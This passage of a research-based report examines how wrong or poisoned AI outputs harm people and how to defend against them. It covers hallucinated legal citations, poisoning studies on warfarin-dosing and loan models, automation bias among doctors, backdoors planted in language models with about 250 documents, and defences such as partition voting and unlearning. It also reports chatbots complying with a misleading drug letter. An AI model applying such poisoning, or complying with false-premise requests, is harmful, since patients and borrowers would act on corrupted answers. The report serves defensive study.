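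The trend is also uncertain. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) counted 574 US cases in the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025. But Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Both can be true if the first quarter was unusually busy. The fall may mean that people check more, that models hallucinate less, that judges have stopped mentioning the problem, or that many recent decisions have not yet been counted.

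Many of those harmed had no lawyer. Legal Reader cites an analysis by the company LawDistrict in which 60% of the US cases involved people representing themselves, who may not know that a chatbot can invent a case. One of them, in Maine, cited two invented cases in 2023, and the court dismissed the complaint and imposed legal costs. The claim may have failed anyway. Charlotin told the news agency AFP that some lawyers who file invented citations still win because they were right about the case itself (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, The Straits Times, 2026).

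Opponents and courts lose time looking for cases that do not exist, and judges may find their names on opinions they never wrote. Lawyers also pay fines. A federal court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700 in penalties and costs, according to KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). Legal Reader reports that recorded penalties of this kind total more than $1.15 million.

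A lawyer can catch a citation error in minutes by looking up the source, but such errors often go unnoticed until an opponent or judge reads the filing. In Louisiana, a law clerk found invented quotations in a lawyer's draft. The lawyer then asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations and fined the lawyer $1,000.

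Specialised tools reduce the problem but do not remove it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research systems that used retrieval still gave invented material 17% to 33% of the time. Newer systems may do better, but a lawyer who relies on such a tool without checking its output still takes a considerable risk.

### Simulated harm: warfarin doses

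Poisoning of medical data is easier to study in simulations, because researchers can corrupt a model without using it on patients. Warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, suits such studies because the right dose varies widely between people, and too much causes bleeding while too little allows clots. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) tested attacks on models that predict a patient's weekly dose from facts such as genes and other medicines, using records from a collection covering 5,700 patients.

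The researchers measured how much poisoning changed each patient's predicted dose. The table gives the results for LASSO, a common type of linear model, when a fifth of the training data was poisoned.

| Share of patients | Change in predicted dose |
|---|---|
| 90% | at least 37% |
| 75% | at least 93% |
| 50% | at least 139% |
| 25% | at least 224% |
| 10% | at least 359% |

When only 8% of the data was poisoned, half of the doses changed by about 75% or more. For a patient who should take 30 mg a week, the median dose in the study, a 139% increase would mean taking about 72 mg.

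The attack caused very large errors, which are easy to spot. A pharmacist would probably question a dose more than twice the usual one, and a clinic whose model recommended such doses to half of its patients would switch it off within days. People would therefore act on only a small share of the bad doses, even though the error rate had risen almost as far as it could. The attack also assumed a powerful attacker, who knew the training data and method and controlled a fifth of the records.

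A later simulation is more worrying because its attacker needed much less. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) also used warfarin records, pooled by 59 research groups that each supplied 1.7% of the data on average. The simulated attacker poisoned 2% of the data, about what one dishonest contributor could manage, while knowing nothing about the model and having only a smaller, similar dataset.

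A dose counted as acceptable if it was within 20% of the right one. Poisoning the training data raised the typical model's average error by 29% and cut the rate of acceptable doses by about 21%. Of the seven types of model tested, six lost between 11% and 22% of their acceptable doses. The seventh, which gives less weight to extreme records during training, lost none.

Such moderate errors are more likely to reach patients. A dose 30% too high can look normal because it is the right dose for some other patients. Doctors could notice the error from the regular blood tests of patients on warfarin, but only after the patient has taken the wrong dose for days or weeks. The groups that pooled the data could notice earlier by comparing one another's contributions. Neither simulation measured bleeding or clots, so the dosing errors don't directly show how many patients would be injured.

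### Simulated harm: loan rates

Jagielski and colleagues also attacked models that predicted interest rates on loans from Lending Club, an online lending platform. With a fifth of the data poisoned, one attack gave the LASSO model a mean squared error of 0.0376, on a scale where 0 is the lowest interest rate and 1 the highest. The typical error is the square root of that, 0.19, so if rates ran from 5% to 30%, the model would be off by almost five percentage points. Some of that error existed before the attack, because the model already fitted the loan data poorly.

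In real use, borrowers the model overcharged would lose money, and few could tell, because an applicant sees only the rate offered, not the rate a sound model would have set. Those who compared lenders would go elsewhere. Borrowers the model undercharged would accept, so the lender would be left with many loans at rates too low to cover their risk, as Zillow was left with homes it had overpaid for. The lender might not discover this until borrowers stopped repaying, months or years after it made the loans.

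## Why users fail to notice wrong outputs

To catch a wrong output, a user needs knowledge that does not come from the model, a reason to spend time checking, and a cue that something is off. A nurse who has given a drug for years knows roughly how much a child should get. If an overdose would be dangerous, she has a reason to check, and the cue might be a dose of 440 mg where she expected about 200 mg. Automation bias is the habit of accepting an automated recommendation despite evidence against it.

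People who are unsure of an answer often hesitate or leave gaps, and listeners learn to treat this as a warning. A language model can write a false answer as fluently and confidently as a true one, so users may not get that warning. In *When Helpfulness Backfires* (2025), Chen, Gao and colleagues asked five models for a letter telling people that a brand-name drug had new side effects and that they should take the generic version instead. The two were the same drug, and earlier tests had shown that the models could match such names almost perfectly. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still complied in all 50 cases.

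These models are old now, but even they improved with a small change to the prompt. When the researchers added that the model could refuse and should first recall the facts, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused and correctly explained why in 47 of 50 cases. However, a user has to suspect a problem before thinking to add such a reminder.

### Why doubt wears off

Suppose a user questions a share $q_w$ of wrong outputs and a smaller share $q_r$ of right ones. If a share $e$ of $N$ outputs is wrong, then

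$$\text{doubts} = N\big[e\,q_w + (1-e)\,q_r\big] \qquad \text{missed errors} = N\,e\,(1-q_w)$$

The table uses 30% for $q_w$ and 5% for $q_r$, and counts cases per 1,000 outputs.

| | 2% of outputs wrong | 6% of outputs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs questioned | 6 | 18 |
| Right outputs questioned | 49 | 47 |
| All doubts | 55 | 65 |
| Share of doubts that are justified | 11% | 28% |
| Missed errors | 14 | 42 |

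When 2% of a model's outputs are wrong, nearly nine in ten of the outputs a user doubts turn out to be correct. If each check takes three minutes, the user spends about 27 minutes checking for every error found. A busy user will soon check less, which is sensible if a typical error takes less than 27 minutes to fix.

If a corrupted update triples the error rate, the missed errors also triple, but the user's doubts rise only from 55 to 65 per 1,000 outputs. A person who reads 100 outputs a week would have one more doubt a week, which is hard to notice because chance alone moves the weekly number by about two. A user who recorded how each doubt turned out would see a much clearer change, with justified doubts rising from six to 18 per 1,000 outputs. Few people keep such a record, and those who have stopped checking outputs can't keep one.

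If wrong answers look exactly like right ones, users question both at the same rate, say 5%. They then question 50 of every 1,000 answers whatever the error rate, so they can't tell from their impression of the model whether it is getting worse.

### Laypeople and medical answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, a preprint of a paper published in *NEJM AI*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 patient questions from the health platform HealthTap, along with the doctors' answers. They had GPT-3 answer the same questions, and four physicians rated 56% of its answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy.

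The researchers then recruited 300 people online, 100 for each of three experiments, and showed each person ten answers. In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance, yet rated their confidence at almost 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

In the second experiment, participants judged whether each answer was valid without knowing who wrote it. They accepted 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. They were also about as willing to follow the low-accuracy advice (3.85 out of 5) as the high-accuracy advice (4.00) or the doctors' (3.68).

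The 87% probably overstates how easily outright falsehoods fool people. An answer could count as low-accuracy even if one physician called it accurate and the other three said "maybe", so some of these answers were only doubtful. The participants were also imagining themselves as patients and could not ask follow-up questions. The doctors' style may have hurt their ratings, since participants found their answers harder to understand than the AI's.

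People with some medical training also followed wrong advice. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested chatbots with ASHAs, India's community health workers. In clear-cut cases, the workers followed 84.7% of the correct advice and 58.7% of the wrong advice.

The next table repeats the earlier calculation with both results. "Not valid" and "did not follow" count as doubts, and the assumed share of wrong answers is 2%.

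| | Wrong answers questioned | Right answers questioned | Share of doubts that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 30% | 5% | 11% |
| Laypeople (Shekar and colleagues) | 13% | 5% | 5% |
| Community health workers | 41% | 15% | 5% |

The health workers questioned far more wrong answers than the laypeople did, but they also questioned more right ones. In both groups, only about one in 20 of the questioned answers would be wrong, so neither group would gain much from doubting.

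### Questions outside medicine

An AI answer can also stop people from admitting that they do not know. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), with 310 participants, the researchers prepared three AI answers to each question, all wrong. People who could see the AI's answers were still less willing to say "I don't know". In a later experiment, which offered some participants money for accuracy, AI advice nearly doubled people's reported confidence. Someone who would otherwise have left the answer blank or asked a colleague may pass on a wrong answer and feel sure of it.

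*The Decision to Verify* (2026) studied people searching for information with a chatbot. People who trusted chatbots more did better when its answers were correct but worse when its first answer was wrong. When the first answer was wrong, people more familiar with chatbots also did worse, while those who found the task harder did better, perhaps because the difficulty gave them a reason to keep looking. Temperament may also matter. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), advisors more often persuaded people who scored high on a scale of susceptibility to persuasion, though the link was reliable only in one of three experiments and in the pooled data.

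People are much less willing to use a chatbot again when they learn that its answer was wrong. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants saw chatbots answer questions on subjects such as gardening and medicine, then learned whether each answer was right. They rated their willingness to use the chatbot again at 3.58 on average after a right answer and 1.76 after a wrong one. Outside an experiment, usually nobody tells the user that an answer was wrong. A person who takes a slightly wrong dose or pays a slightly wrong price may never find out, and so may keep trusting the tool as much as before.

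### Doctors who received deliberately wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases using the usual resources and, if they wished, ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

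The doctors who received sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The errors affected only half of the cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the other half, the gap on the cases with errors was about 28 points.

Automation bias may not explain the whole gap. Both groups had the AI, so a doctor who ignored every flawed recommendation would still have missed the help that the other group received. That help was probably small, though. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an earlier trial with 50 physicians in which those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases, so doctors sometimes ignore good advice as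 well as follow bad advice.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulation in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

Sánchez also points out that the Pakistani trial had no untrained doctors for comparison. The 20 hours of training did not remove the problem but may have reduced it.

### How far expertise protects

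Experts resist wrong advice better than novices, but they still sometimes follow it. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The table shows the percentage of mammograms that the radiologists categorized correctly.

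| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups were within three points of one another. A hospital that tested its staff only while the tool worked well would not know which of them could catch its mistakes. The experiment exaggerates the danger in some ways, because a working product would make far fewer than 12 errors in 40 and no patient's care depended on the answers. But rarer errors might be even easier to miss, because users have longer to build up trust.

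Less experienced users seem more likely to follow wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a breast-imaging simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, in which the more advanced trainees had much lower odds of following wrong advice than the less advanced ones (odds ratio 0.09). If a junior trainee had an even chance of following wrong advice, a senior one would have a chance of about 8%. The effect is very strong, but the sample is very small, and the trainees read descriptions of images instead of the images themselves. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that juniors and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often, and that people defer more when an output is harder to check.

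Experts can also miss what a tool leaves out. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it.

These figures suggest how many cancers a degraded tool could cause readers to miss. Suppose a tool flags 90% of cancers and readers confirm all of those. If readers find 71% of the cancers the tool misses, they miss 29 of every 1,000 cancers overall, and if they find 39%, they miss 61. If the tool flags only 70% after a corrupted update, readers miss 87 in the first case and 183 in the second. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so the 39% figure may be too pessimistic.

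People may defer to wrong advice for reasons that have little to do with machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it to either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced the doctors' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

The radiologists could compare the suggestion with their own knowledge of the subject. Familiarity with chatbots is a different kind of expertise, and in *The Decision to Verify* it was associated with worse results when the answer was wrong. Subject knowledge also has limits, because targeted poisoning works best on rare subjects, such as an unusual drug, where even a good doctor may know too little to check the answer.

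### Losing the skill to check

People who stop practising a task because a tool does it for them may become worse at spotting the tool's errors. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect in four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others.

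The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards on days when the software was off, a fall of 6 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

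The most serious objection is that doctors may have found fewer growths because they were tired or hurried, as Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. The clinics did 1,382 colonoscopies with and without AI in the second period, against 795 in the first, partly because Poland had suspended its national screening programme and the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. Osmani also doubted that people with an average of 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, though they might have changed their habits.

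Even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before the clinics had any AI. Because such software usually raises detection, something else may have lowered it throughout the second period, such as the workload or a different mix of patients. The data also fit the explanation that Budzyń and colleagues prefer. They argue that doctors' unaided performance had fallen, and that trials comparing AI with such doctors exaggerate what the software adds.

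The patients in the second period were also younger, with a median age of 59 compared with 62 in the first, and older people have more adenomas. The effect remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they divided age only into under 60 and over. The detection rate of the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while that of the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. If the first period was unusually good, the rate would tend to fall afterward without any loss of skill. The number of advanced adenomas per patient did not change.

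Two other studies found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of patients in the three phases. For seven less experienced doctors the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. The AI helped this second group while they used it, but after adjustment their rate in the last phase was no different from that in the first.

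The other study, by Okumura and colleagues, covered more than 4,700 matched cases over three years at a single centre. The research team included developers of the software. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, reports no decline in doctors' performance in colonoscopies without AI, and some improvement among those who were already good at finding adenomas. The editorial also contrasts this result with a fall "especially among less experienced endoscopists" in the Polish study, but all of the Polish doctors were experienced.

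Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the Polish study, offer a way to reconcile the results. They measured doctors after the AI was removed, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any harm may therefore fade once people stop using the tool. This is only partly reassuring, because doctors need to notice the model's errors while they are still using it.

The Polish researchers call their study hypothesis-generating in a reply printed with a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that doctors may be moving their attention to other parts of the job, and that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals let the old skill lapse. They recommend that staff regularly work with the AI off, and that hospitals keep separate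 records of how staff perform with and without it. Nobody has yet measured how well such practice sessions work.

### Warnings and ratings

A warning on every answer does not show the user which answers are wrong. Suppose a notice that the chatbot can make mistakes doubles how often the user doubts its outputs, from 30% to 60% of wrong ones and from 5% to 10% of right ones. At a 2% error rate, missed errors fall from 14 to 8 per 1,000 outputs, but doubts rise from 55 to 110, and still only 11% of them are justified. The user does twice the work with the same low success rate, so the warning's effect will probably fade. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomised trial whose title states that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail.

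A rating for each answer can do better because it points to particular errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had again planted serious errors in the recommendations for three cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus a score and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

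That is about half of the 14-point drop that flawed advice caused among doctors in the earlier trial, though the trials used different models and can't be compared exactly. The doctors saw the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so the effect of each is unknown.

Such ratings depend on the other models being right. In the trial, the researchers had planted the errors in one model's recommendations, so there was no reason to expect the same errors from the three rating models. But if a falsehood has spread across the public web, several developers may have trained on it, and the light may turn green for a wrong answer. A poisoned model's own stated confidence is even less useful. On the health questions, Llama stayed almost certain of its answers after reading a false page.

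A chatbot's presentation can also change how people use it. The Indian community health workers followed 90% of the wrong advice from a version called ASHA-Friend-Bot, but only 9.1% of the wrong advice from one called Health-Dept-Bot. They still followed 90.5% of Health-Dept-Bot's correct advice. The label was the same on right and wrong answers, so the workers must have used their own knowledge to tell them apart, perhaps because an official adviser made them compare its advice with their training. This effect is the largest of any remedy here, but the study's estimates are imprecise, and a label would not help people who lack that knowledge.

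### Sources and explanations

Explanations help users notice wrong answers less than one might expect. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a language model's explanation gives reasons why the answer is correct, which are not necessarily the reasons the model produced it. A false answer can therefore come with a persuasive argument. Sánchez warns that an explanation can raise trust without helping a doctor tell right answers from wrong ones. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which explanations reduced overreliance only when they made checking the answer easier or more worthwhile than trusting the AI.

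By that standard, links to sources ought to help, because opening a link is quicker than starting a search. This is an inference from the studies of explanations, and how much links help probably depends on how many people open them.

Links don't help users catch an error when the linked sources are poisoned. Someone who looked up bixonimania at the end of 2024 could have found four or five sources, but all of them traced back to one researcher who had made it up, so together they were no better evidence than a single source. To notice this, a user has to check where each source got its information, which takes much longer than counting links.

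### Answering first and checking twice

Users can also commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Researchers call this one form of cognitive forcing, which means changing the software to make people think for themselves. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* reports that such methods reduced overreliance in earlier work, although most studies of overreliance used multiple-choice decisions, which are simpler than most real work.

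The method gives users the missing cue. A nurse who writes down "about 200 mg" before the tool shows 440 mg will notice the gap. Without her own figure, she might see 440 mg and find reasons to think it is right. The method also works against poisoned sources, because her estimate does not come from the model. It catches large errors better than moderate ones. If she only questions differences above 50%, she will miss a dose that is 30% too high, the kind of error the subtler warfarin attack produced.

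Answering before seeing the tool's output takes time on every case, and it does little for someone who doesn't know the subject. A patient with sore eyes who has never heard of bixonimania has no estimate to write down. The nurse's estimate is also less independent if she learned her doses from the tool. After she has used a poisoned version for two years, "about 440 mg" might look normal to her.

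A second check helps people who lack the knowledge to spot errors themselves, provided it is independent. If a pharmacist catches 60% of the errors that the nurse misses, the 14 missed errors per 1,000 fall to between five and six. The pharmacist will probably catch fewer after seeing the tool's dose with the nurse's approval, since doctors followed wrong advice from a supposed human expert as readily as from an AI. The pharmacist should therefore work out the dose from the patient's details before seeing the tool's answer. Asking a second chatbot is a weaker check, because it may have learned from the same web pages or retrieved the same false document.

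The benefits of AI can tempt organisations to remove the second check. Sánchez reports on a Swedish trial that assigned about 106,000 women to either standard breast screening, in which two readers examine each mammogram, or screening with AI support. With AI, readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, and their workload fell by 44%. Women in the AI group were no more likely to develop a cancer between screenings. These results support using the tool while it works. However, a programme that cuts nearly half of its readings has fewer human judgements to compare with the AI's, so a gradual decline in the model could go unnoticed for longer.

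## Keeping bad data out, repairing the model and correcting past outputs

If a developer learns that one hospital recorded its patients' weights in pounds, repairing the damage requires knowing which records came from that hospital, which versions of the model were trained on them, and which patients received a dose from those versions. The developer can work this out only if someone kept track of it from the start.

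### Before training

A provenance record lists who supplied each item of data, when it arrived and which versions of the model were trained on it. The NSA's guidance also recommends hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents. If someone edits the file later, the code no longer matches, so checking it can reveal that a dishonest employee has overwritten genuine records. Hashes can't detect data that was already false when it arrived.

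Limiting how much any one source can contribute also helps, if the limit applies to each subject separately. Suppose a developer with 1,000 dosing records accepts at most ten from each source, and only five honest records concern a certain rare condition. One bad source can stay within the limit and still outnumber the honest records two to one. If no source could supply more than a fifth of the records on any subject, the bad source could add only one. However, if all five honest records came from the same specialist hospital, the developer would have to discard most of them. An attacker could also get around the limit by running many websites, unless the developer checks who owns them.

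Screening removes suspicious items, such as impossible values and text from sites known to publish falsehoods. It misses plausible falsehoods because it checks how an item looks or compares with other data, and a plausible falsehood looks like a true statement.

Developers can also estimate how strongly each training example affects the model. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) did this in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* with models fine-tuned to summarise articles. They planted summaries that reversed an article's tone, added abuse, changed a fact or introduced a stereotype. They then estimated how much each training example had changed the model's performance on clean articles, and ran further checks on the most influential fifth.

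With 10% of the data poisoned, that fifth contained 71% to 86% of the planted examples, depending on the model and the attack. The further checks reportedly caught 84% to 94%, a higher share, so this figure presumably counts only planted examples that were already in the influential fifth. If so, the method found 60% to 80% of all the planted examples. The researchers had also matched the checks to the four attacks, so the checks might miss a different kind of falsehood.

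*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes protecting the most vulnerable cases first, because targeted poisoning leaves no visible sign in the dataset as a whole. Each of the study's 900 attacks poisoned 1% of an image classifier's training data to make it misclassify one picture of a plane. About 59% of the attacks succeeded in all eight trials, while 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of trials. Pictures that a model trained on clean data classified inconsistently during its training were generally easier to attack. A developer could therefore find these cases in advance and check the related training data by hand, but would need data known to be clean to train that model.

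### Trimmed averages

If bad data gets past these checks, a training method that limits its influence can reduce the harm. Suppose ten hospitals train a shared model. Each uses its own patients' data to calculate an update for every parameter, and a central computer averages the updates. For one parameter, nine hospitals send values between 0.08 and 0.12 that average 0.10, and a corrupted one sends 5.00. The ordinary average is 0.59. A trimmed average drops the highest and lowest values first, which gives about 0.10.

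*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) (the name refers to participants who may send anything at all) proves that the error of this method shrinks roughly in line with

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

where $m$ is the number of participants, $n$ the number of records each one holds and $\alpha$ the share of participants who are corrupt. The second term is the ordinary effect of chance, and it shrinks as more participants join. The first is the cost of the corrupt participants, and it shrinks only if each participant has more records.

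An attacker who sends 0.12 instead of 5.00 avoids the trimming and still moves the average a little. These small shifts can add up across a model's millions of parameters. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that, without strong assumptions about the data, the error of a trimmed average grows with the square root of the number of parameters. Trimming can also discard honest information, because a hospital that treats mostly patients with failing kidneys may send unusual updates.

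### Voting among separate models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a way to guarantee that a limited number of bad items can't change a particular answer. The method splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote. A formula assigns each item to a part using only the item's contents, so adding one item never moves another to a different part.

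Suppose 1,000 models vote 560 to 440. Adding or removing one item changes one part of the data, and at worst that part's model switches sides. The leading answer then loses a vote and its rival gains one, so the gap of 120 shrinks by two. Sixty such changes produce a tie, which gives a guarantee of

$$\left\lfloor\frac{560-440}{2}\right\rfloor = 60$$

added or removed items, or 59 if ties go to the rival. Editing an item can move it to another part, so an edit counts as one removal and one addition, and the guarantee covers 30 edited items. To withstand 250 planted documents, the number that was enough to plant a backdoor in a language model, the vote would have to be at least 750 to 250.

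The method works without anyone identifying the bad items. But it guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so if most of the 1,000 models learned the same widespread falsehood, the vote returns that falsehood. The method is least reliable on rare subjects. If only 50 training records concern patients with failing kidneys, at least 950 of the 1,000 models were trained on no such records, and the vote will probably favour the full dose even with no attacker.

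Splitting the data also lowers accuracy, because each model learns from less data. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results for handwritten digits, small colour photographs and traffic signs. The last column gives the number of training pictures that could be added or removed with at least half of the test pictures still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

| Pictures | Parts | Training pictures per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
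|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photographs | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Digits are easy enough to learn from 50 examples, so the vote lowers accuracy only slightly on them. For photographs, splitting the training data into 1,000 parts instead of 50 cut accuracy from 70% to 45%, and the guarantee disappeared because fewer than half of the answers were right to begin with. The extra computation comes mainly when the system is used, because 1,000 models have to answer every question.

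Accuracy falls much less if the attacker can change only labels. Each model can then learn general features from every picture without its label, and use the labels in its own part of the data for the last step. With 1,000 parts, the models' vote on photographs was 89% accurate and withstood 392 changed labels.

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) showed that such a large number of parts may be unnecessary. Levine and Feizi assume that one bad item is enough to change a model's vote, but a model trained on thousands of examples is usually harder to change. Suppose ten models vote eight to two and each would need 40 changed labels to switch. The older calculation guarantees the answer against only three changed labels, but at least four models have to switch before the rival answer wins,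 which takes 160 changed labels. On photographs, the new method with ten parts withstood up to 26.5% more changed labels than the older one with 1,000. Its exact calculation applies only to changed labels, and to an idealised network with infinitely wide layers.

### Voting with language models

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends voting to the later training of small language models. The researchers split 50,000 examples of software tool use into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For half of the test requests, an attacker would have to corrupt at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system choose a particular wrong tool. The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, against 40% for the model without fine-tuning. The comparison does not include a single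 model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so it does not show how much splitting the data reduced accuracy. On one graphics processor, each answer took 150 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model.

Free text is harder to protect, because each word depends on the words before it. Ghitu and Wicker also split a set of human preferences between answers into 20 parts and trained models with 1 billion to 4 billion parameters on them. With basic voting, they could guarantee an average of about the first six tokens of a response if one example was corrupted, and half a token or less if nine were. A better voting rule raised these averages to about eight tokens and one token.

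The method does better in practice than its guarantee suggests, because real attackers are weaker than the worst case the guarantee covers. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data to make models mention a chosen company or person. The attack's highest success rate against a single model was 49%, and voting cut that to 6% for the same model and target.

These guarantees do not cover pre-training. Splitting the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3 into 500 parts would leave 30 billion tokens for each model. By the ratio of tokens to parameters in the backdoor experiment, that suits a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than the models companies sell.

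### Going back to an earlier version

Once testers find a fault, the quickest repair is to restore a version from before the damage. To find one among 24 archived monthly versions, the operator tests the middle version on the affected subject, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Five tests are enough if the damage persists in every later version.

When corruption builds up slowly, a model probably learns from bad data before tests can measure a fault, so the operator should restore a version older than the last one that passed. Provenance records can give a better date for when the bad data entered. The restored model will lack everything learned since, such as a new drug's side effects, and it will pick up the fault again if the bad data stays in the next update.

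### Retraining without the bad data

Retraining from scratch without the corrupted items removes their influence completely only if the developer has found all of them. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that when researchers manipulated 1% of a training set, retraining did not remove the effects even after they had identified 80% of the manipulated items. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, explain that the remaining items plant the backdoor again. If an attacker planted 1,000 documents and the developer removed 750, the remaining 250 would still be enough to plant a backdoor, going by the 250-document experiment.

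This is a serious weakness because the screening of summaries probably missed at least a fifth of the planted examples. Retraining a large language model is also expensive and does not repair other models trained on the faulty model's output.

### Making a model forget

Researchers have looked for cheaper methods, which they call machine unlearning. One approach continues training on the clean data in the hope that the model will overwrite what it learned from the rest. Another, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step, so that the model gets worse at predicting the bad examples:

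$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{bad}}(\theta_t)$$

The formula differs from ordinary training only in its plus sign. It can make a model less likely to name "Marseille" as the capital of France, but it doesn't train the model to answer "Paris".

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. None consistently matched retraining, even though each method had a complete list of the poisoned items and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training.

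The methods did best against indiscriminate poisoning. An image classifier trained on 50,000 pictures, 750 of them poisoned, was 81.7% accurate. Retraining it without the poisoned pictures raised its accuracy to 89.2%. Continued training on clean pictures instead raised it to 87.7%, recovering about four fifths of the lost accuracy. Gradient ascent reduced the same model to random guessing. No method completely removed the effects of targeted poisoning or backdoors, and a method that helped an image classifier often failed on a language model. Most of the methods nevertheless appeared to have worked when judged by a standard privacy test, which checks for traces of particular training examples in a model.

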